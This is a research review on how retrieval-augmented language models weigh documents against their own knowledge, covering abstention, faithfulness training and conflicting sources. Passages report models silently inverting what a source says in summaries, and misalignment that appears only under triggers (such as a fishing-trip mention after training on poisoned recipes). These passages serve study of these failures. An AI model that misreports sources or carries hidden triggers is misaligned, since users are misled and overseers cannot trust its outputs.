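| Qwen3.6 27B, with reasoning | 56.6 | 2.1 | 33.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 32.4 |

The study reports that 35 of 39 models lean towards over-answering, although the averages in its table give 34. The 39 entries cover 27 models, 12 of which appear both with and without written reasoning. Reasoning usually made over-answering worse. Across the Qwen3 family, it raised average over-answering from 33.7 to 59.7 per cent. The study suggests that reinforcement learning is partly responsible, because it often rewards correct answers and treats "I don't know" as a mistake. In Qwen3.5 9B, however, over-answering fell from 32.1 to 17.3 per cent with reasoning.

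Some of these unsupported answers come from memory. In the study, *knowledge leakage* is the share of insufficient passages on which the model still gives the reference answer. For the Llama models, leakage averaged 14.7 per cent, compared with 36.4 per cent for over-answering. For Qwen3.5 with reasoning, the figures were 6.9 and 46.6 per cent. Most over-answers therefore did not match the reference answer.

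That key misses some answers from memory. In one counterfactual passage, the singer Camila Cabello's native language is Catalan, and Llama 3.3 70B correctly reports this. When the sentence stating this is removed, the model mentions that she was born in Havana and answers "Spanish". The reference answer is still "Catalan", so "Spanish" counts as an ordinary error rather than leakage. The effect on the scores is large. One version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained until it almost never abstained, had a leakage rate of 30.0 per cent on ConFiQA questions from the true passages and 1.8 per cent on the same questions from the counterfactual ones.

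### Training data without abstentions

The same study used reinforcement learning to train models on different mixtures of sufficient and insufficient passages. When the passage was insufficient, the model gained a point for abstaining and lost a point for answering. When the passage was sufficient, it gained a point for a correct answer, received zero for a wrong answer and lost a point for abstaining. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the four parts of the benchmark, were as follows.

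| Training examples with a sufficient passage | Over-answering (%) | Over-abstention (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.7 | 8.7 | 33.4 |
| None | 5.1 | 74.4 | 0.0 |
| 25% | 16.3 | 15.7 | 52.8 |
| 50% | 13.1 | 14.5 | 62.2 |
| 75% | 37.4 | 5.8 | 48.8 |
| All | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Adding answerable examples generally increased over-answering, and adding unanswerable ones increased over-abstention. The model trained only on answerable examples answered almost every question, whatever the passage contained. A second reward, which penalised wrong answers and abstentions equally, gave a similar pattern.

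A model trained on a balanced mixture of sufficient and insufficient passages can still learn the wrong cue if each kind of passage comes with a different type of question. When every multi-hop question in training had a sufficient passage and every single-hop question an insufficient one, Llama 3.1 8B learned to go by the type of question. It over-answered on 63 per cent of multi-hop test questions and over-abstained on 62 per cent of single-hop ones. Training on each question with both kinds of passage avoided this.

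The table suggests that SSFO should increase over-answering, because Tang and colleagues leave "I don't know" replies out of its training pairs. The SSFO benchmarks cannot confirm this prediction because they do not measure whether a model declines when the passage lacks the answer.

The comparison is also imperfect because the reinforcement learning above took away a point for every mistaken abstention, whereas SSFO's loss does not directly penalise "I don't know", which is neither the preferred answer nor the negative. SSFO does penalise the closed-book answer when a passage is in the prompt, which might reduce leakage. A model that has stopped using its memory could abstain more often, or invent an answer that only sounds as if it came from the passage. Trust-Align is closer evidence because it also uses DPO. When Song and colleagues left the unanswerable questions out of its training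 data, the Llama 3 version never abstained in one of their tests.

SSFO could also train models to abstain without human-written answers. For some of the MS MARCO questions, a second training pair could use the passage with the answer removed, with "I don't know" as the preferred response and the closed-book answer as the rejected one. The edited passages would need checking. When *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* used Qwen3 32B to remove answers from passages, two postgraduate students rejected between a fifth and a quarter of the results.

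### Should the document always win?

In May 2024, a search engine's AI told users to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. *Don't Pick a Winner* points out that both answers were faithful to the retrieved pages, a forum joke and a satirical article, and that the model had already learned enough to recognise both as false. A model trained always to prefer the document will repeat such errors even when it could have caught them.

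*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) notes that a system that answers faithfully from a corrupted document does well on current metrics, so faithfulness scores don't reveal the error. Some benchmarks even reward it. SSFO's gains on NQ-Swap, for example, mean that the trained models repeated false statements more often. The main SSFO and Context-DPO results don't cover documents written to deceive, which differ from NQ-Swap's crude substitutions.

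The counterfactual passages in the ConFiQA benchmark are false, so a model trained to follow them learns to give up true beliefs for false statements. The training assumes that the same habit will help when the model's beliefs are out of date. The usual argument for it is that the model's memory is less reliable than the document. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds ConFiQA to its training data for this reason, but describes the benchmark's examples as cases in which the model's knowledge is incorrect.

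A better defence is that users often want to know what the document says. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes requests to report a source from requests for advice. Software that extracts data from clinical notes should record the symptoms a patient describes, even if they conflict with medical knowledge. But someone who asks whether to drink bleach should get a warning, even if the retrieved page recommends it.

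Many RAG questions don't fit neatly into either group. An employee who asks how long customers have to return a product wants the company's policy as written, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together wants the truth. The two prompts can have the same form, a passage followed by a question, so a habit the model learns from that form will affect both.

### How reliable is the source?

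*Don't Pick a Winner* argues that no fixed rule can settle conflicts between a document and a model's memory. It gives a system one point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. If a share $\pi$ of the documents is right, the average score of any fixed rule is

$$S(\pi)=\pi\,S(1)+(1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

where $S(1)$ is its score when all documents are right and $S(0)$ its score when all are wrong. This is a straight line. A system that knows $\pi$ can switch rules as it changes, so it always does at least as well as any one line. Under this scoring, it should answer only when the answer is more likely than not to be right.

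A made-up example shows how the best choice changes. Suppose that a model's memory is right 60 per cent of the time, that its errors are independent of the document's, and that two wrong answers never agree. If 95 per cent of documents are right, the two sources conflict on 43 per cent of questions:

- The document is right and the memory wrong on $0.95\times0.40=38$ per cent of questions.
- The memory is right and the document wrong on $0.05\times0.60=3$ per cent.
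- Both are wrong on the remaining 2 per cent.

The document is then right in 88 per cent of conflicts, so the model should follow it. If only half of the documents are right, the document is right in 29 per cent of conflicts and the model's memory in 43 per cent. Each is more likely to be wrong than right, so the model should abstain.

To test the argument, the researchers built GRACE, a benchmark that keeps the question fixed and changes the Wikidata facts supplied with it. They then gave each model wrong facts for questions it could answer correctly on its own. Used as ordinary readers, free to draw on their own knowledge, Qwen3.5 35B answered correctly on only 8.2 per cent of these wrong contexts and Llama 3.1 8B on 12.0 per cent.

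Wrong facts in the context mainly stopped Llama from answering. It gave a wrong answer on 19.9 per cent of these contexts and abstained on most of the others. Amplifying the context made it abstain less and answer wrongly more often, on 47.9 per cent of contexts with CAD and 69.7 per cent with AdaCAD, while the share of correct answers stayed between 11 and 13 per cent. AdaCAD also had the best score of any method when the context was right.

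AdaCAD amplifies the context more when the context changes the model's predictions more. On wrong contexts, its average weight was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when that answer was also wrong, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A disagreement between the model and the context therefore shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. SSFO builds its preference pairs from a similar contrast between answers with and without a document, so its pairs don't show which source is wrong either. The study did not test SSFO or Context-DPO. Running them on GRACE would show whether they also turn abstentions into errors.

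The study's own system first has the model write notes from memory and estimates how reliable each note is. It then uses a user-supplied value of $\pi$ to choose an answer or abstain. On GRACE it scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best alternatives. It did less well on questions about housing law, where the models had little relevant knowledge, scoring 2.0 with Qwen against 11.4 for the ordinary reader. On another external test, it gave an average probability of 49 per cent to answers that were right 18 per cent of the time. It also depends on an estimate of how often the documents are right, which the operator of a new system may not have.

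### Training a model to choose

DPO can also train a model to choose between a document and its own memory. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind RHIO, call this goal *situated faithfulness*. A model has it to the extent that it answers correctly both when the document is right and when it is wrong.

The CR-DPO training method first compares the model's closed-book answer with the known correct one. If the closed-book answer is wrong, the researchers give the model a correct document and have it explain why the document should be trusted over its own answer. This explanation is the preferred text. To get the rejected text, they falsely tell the model that the document is wrong and have it argue for its own answer. If the closed-book answer is right, they supply a false document, so the preferred text is the argument for the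 model's answer and the rejected text is the argument for the document. The model generates both texts itself, as in SSFO, but CR-DPO penalises the argument for the wrong answer, so it needs known correct answers, which SSFO does not.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama 3 8B with ordinary prompting and after CR-DPO. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of false documents above which CR-DPO has the higher overall accuracy.

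| Questions | Closed-book | True documents | False documents | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 76.7 | 89.8 → 87.5 | 9.7 → 71.6 | 4 |
| TriviaQA | 69.7 | 96.0 → 85.3 | 12.0 → 61.0 | 18 |
| PopQA | 43.0 | 98.3 → 89.3 | 14.3 → 42.7 | 24 |
| Natural Questions | 42.7 | 87.3 → 76.3 | 12.0 → 36.0 | 31 |
| ClashEval | 19.3 | 88.0 → 86.3 | 10.7 → 13.3 | 40 |
| FreshQA | 32.7 | 91.3 → 70.0 | 2.7 → 29.3 | 44 |

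On TriviaQA, for example, CR-DPO loses 10.7 points on true documents and gains 49.0 on false ones, so it beats ordinary prompting overall when more than $10.7/(10.7+49.0)\approx18$ per cent of documents are false. This break-even share is generally lower where the model knows more. It is highest on FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, because the document is often the only source of the current answer. Huang and colleagues weight the two accuracies equally, which is equivalent to assuming that half of all documents are false. A well-kept company archive would have a far smaller share of false documents, and ordinary prompting would then be better on most of these datasets.

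Training may not be necessary. A simple rule uses the model's closed-book answer when the model is confident enough, and the document otherwise. It averaged 58.7 across the six datasets, compared with 62.4 for CR-DPO and 51.0 for ordinary prompting, and did slightly better than CR-DPO on TriviaQA. For GPT-4o mini, a prompt that warned that the document might be wrong and put the document after the question raised accuracy on TriviaQA's false documents from 12.3 to 48.0 per cent, without lowering accuracy on true ones.

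### Judging documents before the model reads them

If another part of the system filters out unreliable documents, the model can safely follow whatever remains. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each type of source a reliability score and multiplies it by the document's similarity to the query. In a collection of 120 health documents, this reduced the retrieval of planted low-credibility documents, but the test assumed that these could be recognised by their source type. *ConflictRAG* (2026) scores the credibility of sources when documents contradict each other, and reports a 7.1 per cent improvement over hand-written rules. *Trustworthy RAG* screens documents with a fact-checking model, a detector for planted text and a check of whether the documents agree.

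Asking a model to judge a document's credibility from its text may add little. In a preliminary experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b assessed the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, a gain of about one question if the test used all 817.

Faithfulness training can do more or less harm depending on whether a system relies on a filter or on the model itself to reject false documents. With a good filter, the training is mostly useful. But a model that now accepts false text provides no second check, so any false document that gets past the filter is more likely to end up in the answer.

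### Silent changes to false or harmful text

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by changing what a document says when the user asked them to report it. Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template to present a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but models tend to accept only one of the two claims. The researchers asked models to summarise each document and measured how much less often the summaries were faithful when the claim conflicted with the model's beliefs.

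Every model was less faithful to claims it would reject, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version. It was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which faithfully summarised 66.7 per cent of the conflicting documents. The same model almost always accepted Jeripity Venkata's planted sentences, but those were mostly about harmless facts, whereas many of the documents here contain health misinformation or social bias.

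The most serious failure is a silent inversion, in which the summary states the opposite of the source without signalling the change. The developers of Tulu 3 released the model from each stage of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see at which stage the inversions began. On safety-related documents, the 70B model's summaries were 90.9 per cent faithful after supervised fine-tuning and 36.3 per cent after DPO. Silent inversions rose from 6.2 to 46.9 per cent.

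Safety training explains only part of the gap. When the researchers repeated the Tulu 3 training on an 8B model without the safety data, the overall gap after DPO fell from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on safety-related documents but fell slightly on factual and mathematical ones.

DPO may not be the cause either. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that faithful summaries of objectionable text are often the rejected answers in the preference pairs, and acknowledge that a model trained on the same data with another algorithm might learn the same thing. When they rebuilt the pairs with the faithful summary as the preferred answer and repeated only the DPO stage, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The loss can evidently move a model towards a document or away from it, depending on which answers are marked as preferred.

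Some failures in the study were refusals, which a user can see. Claude refused to summarise 46.6 per cent of the safety-related documents and inverted only 1.3 per cent. Silent inversion was also rare with real text, occurring in only two of the 4,592 responses that seven models produced to health-misinformation posts. Most of the unfaithful summaries softened the claim, for example by turning a statement of fact into something the author "claims".

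Telling models to be faithful helped most of them but made five of fifteen worse, including Gemma 3 12B, which lost 6.6 points. Without the instruction, Gemma had often reported a claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer, a pattern the study counts as faithful. The instruction discouraged these disclaimers because it forbade the model to add its own knowledge or opinions.

A disclaimer of this kind gives the user both the document's content and a reason to doubt it, which would answer much of the objection to faithfulness training. Context-DPO discourages such disclaimers because its preferred answers state the false claim without comment. After this training, Llama 3 mostly stopped giving the true answer alongside the passage's false one. Bi and colleagues count this as a gain in faithfulness, but a user with a false document would lose the only warning that it was wrong.

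## Training against what a model knows or believes

Context-DPO rewards a model for stating that Kyiv is in South America, although the model almost certainly knows that it is in Europe. Research on *emergent misalignment* suggests that such training could affect behaviour on unrelated subjects. In the original experiments, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Training a model to give harmless but false answers might have a similar effect.

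No published study appears to have tested for broad misalignment in a model trained for context faithfulness. The available evidence comes from other experiments, so its value depends on how closely their training resembles Context-DPO or SSFO.

### Fine-tuning on answers the model disbelieves

The most relevant experiments are in *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026). The researchers mainly used Qwen3.6-27B and began with questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They prompted the model to answer wrongly, then to rewrite each answer three times to make it worse. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. In one example, the mildest answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the most extreme has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then trained the model on only the questions and wrong answers, without the prompts.

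Two tests measured the model's beliefs. One was a multiple-choice question that offered the true answer and a wrong answer from each level, with the options rotated so that their order did not matter. The other was a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state to score how strongly the model treats a statement as true. The test for misalignment used two sets of open-ended questions unrelated to the training data and counted the answers that an automatic procedure classed as misaligned or concerning.

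After training on arithmetic, misaligned answers rose from 4 per cent at the mildest level to over 60 per cent at the most extreme. In all four subjects, the less the model had believed the training answers beforehand, the more misaligned it became. The trained models gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but still preferred the true answers in the multiple-choice test. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. The experiment does not isolate the effect of belief, because the answers the model disbelieved most were also the most absurd.

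A second experiment changed one fact at a time. The researchers chose 12 facts that the model already believed, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and built three training sets for each:

- The *true* set gives answers based on what really happened.
- The *instructed-false* set comes from a prompt that tells the model to answer incorrectly, using a stated false claim, and never to admit that the claim is false.
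- The *immersive-false* set comes from a prompt that describes a world in which the same claim is true, and tells the model that it knows this.

As before, the prompts were removed, leaving only questions and answers. The researchers then used the probe to measure how much of the true belief survived:

$$b=\frac{\bar t-\bar f}{s}$$

Here $\bar t$ and $\bar f$ are the average scores for true and false statements about the fact, and $s$ is the standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts. A positive $b$ means the model still treats the true version as truer.

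Models with a higher $b$ were more misaligned. For the instructed-false sets, the correlation was 0.96 on one of the two question sets. That figure apparently leaves out Pluto, which produced more misalignment than its score predicted. The immersive-false sets produced less misalignment than the instructed-false sets on nearly every fact, and also at the same value of $b$, so surviving belief cannot be the whole explanation. The two kinds of false answer also differed in wording, enough that a simple word-counting classifier could tell them apart 89 per cent of the time.

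### What the capability checks found

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested other abilities for two of the facts, Brexit and Germany's cannabis law, with one training run for each set. Their charts call the sets "true", "wrong" (instructed-false) and "flip" (apparently immersive-false).

Scores on the exam-style test MMLU stayed within about a point of the untrained model's. With 1,140 questions, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Instruction following on IFEval was five to eight points lower in the "wrong" models than in the "true" ones, and training on true answers also lowered it somewhat. Compliance with harmful requests stayed low and showed no consistent pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was higher after false training than after true training for Brexit (0.042 against 0.020), but lower for the cannabis law (0.018 against 0.038).

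A stable knowledge score therefore does not rule out broad misalignment, and neither does harmless-looking data. Two automatic content filters flagged most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice used for comparison, but at most about 2 per cent of any false-fact set. Context-DPO's sentences about continents and heads of state would presumably pass such filters too.

### How far the analogy holds

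Context-DPO trains models to state things they disbelieve. Bi and colleagues started with the most-visited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 so that models would already remember the facts well. In the Bobby Moore example, the preferred reasoning asserts two falsehoods in a row. No one has used a probe to measure whether the models still believe the true versions after training.

SSFO meets this condition much less often, because its passages are mostly real web text and its preferred answers should therefore contain few statements the model knows to be false. It penalises closed-book answers, many of them true, but making a true answer less likely when a passage is present is not the same as teaching the model to assert a falsehood. Some web passages are wrong or out of date, however. Comparing the preferred answers with the model's confident beliefs would show how many of the roughly 800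 pairs contradict those beliefs.

The passage is the main reason to doubt the analogy. In *Knowingly Wrong*, nothing in a training example explains the false answer once the prompt is removed. Context-DPO keeps the false passage in the prompt, so a model can produce the preferred answer simply by reporting what it has read. This explanation is only implicit, because the preferred answer does not attribute the false claim to the passage.

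The loss also differs. *Knowingly Wrong* used supervised fine-tuning and lists DPO among the methods it did not test. DPO might have a stronger effect because it penalises the true answer directly, or a weaker one because its updates shrink once training has sufficiently widened the gap between the two answers' probabilities.

The experiments do not cover one common use of RAG, supplying facts from after the model's training. The researchers dropped such facts because the model had no belief for the training to contradict. But some new facts do contradict a belief, such as a change of chief executive when the model has learned who the previous one was. A correct update then resembles a falsehood, because both conflict with what the model learned.

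### Misalignment that appears only with a document

A passage could also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 6,000 trivia questions with confidently wrong answers, using a system prompt saying that the model answers trivia incorrectly but is otherwise truthful. This setup is the closest available comparison to a passage that explains a false answer.

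The training prompt prevented misalignment in ordinary tests, but some misalignment returned when the prompt was used again. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6 per cent of the time if it had been trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had been trained on another model's. Training on a model's own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. If this difference carries over to training for context faithfulness, SSFO has an advantage over Context-DPO because it uses the model's own answers rather than answers built from templates.

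For a faithfulness-trained model, the equivalent trigger might be the presence of a retrieved document. A RAG system supplies one with almost every question, so protection that worked only without a document would be of little use. However, a system prompt that asks for wrong answers suggests dishonesty more strongly than a passage containing a false fact does, so a passage could have a much weaker effect.

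This possibility also limits what can be concluded from the TruthfulQA results, because Bi and colleagues ran the test without documents. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes containing poison. The trained model matched the original's accuracy on TruthfulQA and gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

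Training a model to favour its context might make it more susceptible to harmful examples in retrieved documents, even if the training data do no direct harm. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which harmful examples in a prompt made models misbehave more broadly, and instructions to prioritise the context made this worse.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

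ConFiQA already contains the true and false facts needed to test whether the passage protects the model. Researchers could train a separate copy of the same model on each of the following sets, with the same number of DPO updates.

| Prompt during training | Preferred answer | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| False passage and question | False | True |
| Question alone | False | True |
| Unrelated passage and question | False | True |
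| True passage and question | True | False |

They would then ask every copy the same unrelated, open-ended questions, once without a document and once with an ordinary, accurate one. If training on the question alone caused misalignment and training with the false passage caused none in either test, the passage would have prevented it. If the model trained with false passages misbehaved only when given a document, the passage would have made the misalignment conditional on having one. The unrelated passage would show whether the effect depends on supporting text or occurs with any text. Repeating the experiment with supervised fine-tuning would separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

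The test questions need care. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions. If none of 800 independent answers were misaligned, the true rate would probably be below about $3/800\approx0.4$ per cent, but repeated answers to the same eight questions are not independent. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that measured rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and that a loss of ability can be mistaken for misalignment. Their benchmark, EMERGE, tracks eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and compares each model before and after fine-tuning. This would help distinguish a misaligned model from a faithfulness-trained one that had merely started giving very short or copied replies.

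A good first model to test for side effects would be the Tulu 3 model that Zahraei and colleagues retrained with DPO to prefer faithful summaries. They ran no capability or safety tests on it and say they do not know what the improvement made worse.

### Models that never learned the facts

A model cannot be trained against a belief it never acquired. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, pretrained small models on text in which software replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184. The software used the same placeholder for a name throughout a document and left dates and numbers unchanged. It missed 10 to 13 per cent of names. For comparison, the researchers trained models of the same design on the original text.

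They fine-tuned both kinds of model for each benchmark. When the knowledgeless model is in use, software replaces the names in the question and documents, then restores them in the answer. The results below are for the 1-billion-parameter Llama design. All are percentages except those for FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark scored by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
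|---|---|---|
| LAMA (simple facts), closed-book | 34.5 | 3.7 |
| SQuAD, closed-book | 33.1 | 1.7 |
| LAMA, with text | 42.1 | 46.2 |
| SQuAD, with text | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Natural Questions, with text | 16.5 | 19.1 |
| FEVER, with text | 82.7 | 92.1 |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding), average | 64.4 | 65.8 |

The knowledgeless models could recall almost nothing but were better at reading comprehension. Their confidence, which Cohen and colleagues measured by the probability of the answer's first token, was also more accurate. In the largest training runs, which used 20 billion tokens, expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right) fell from 0.104 to 0.076.

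General ability, as measured by SuperGLUE, declined little. The clearest loss was on a test of word meanings, where accuracy fell from 61.2 to 58.8 per cent. The publicly released Llama of the same size, trained on far more text, averaged 68.5 on SuperGLUE, higher than both models. The study did not test mathematics or open-ended conversation, so it cannot show whether a useful chat assistant could do without this knowledge.

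A model that has really lost recall thus fails almost completely on simple closed-book questions. Nothing measured after Context-DPO resembles that, although the only test without documents was multiple-choice. Removing knowledge from a model that already has it also seems difficult. When Cohen and colleagues continued pretraining an ordinary model on anonymised text, its closed-book accuracy fell only from 34.1 to 28.5 per cent. A model trained on anonymised text from the start scored 2.9 per cent.

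The continued training still raised the average score on questions with supporting text from 43.1 to 46.8, about three quarters of the gain from starting afresh. Some of that improvement may come from the extra training alone, since the comparison has no model that continued training on ordinary text for as long. But the result suggests that a model can learn to use documents better while keeping most of what it knows.

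A model with no stored facts can still handle some bad evidence. When the researchers added irrelevant or misleading sentences to the supporting text, the knowledgeless model's score fell from 92.0 to 82.6, less than the ordinary model's drop from 91.2 to 78.5. The original evidence was still in the text, however. If the whole document were false, a knowledgeless model would have no memory to check it against.
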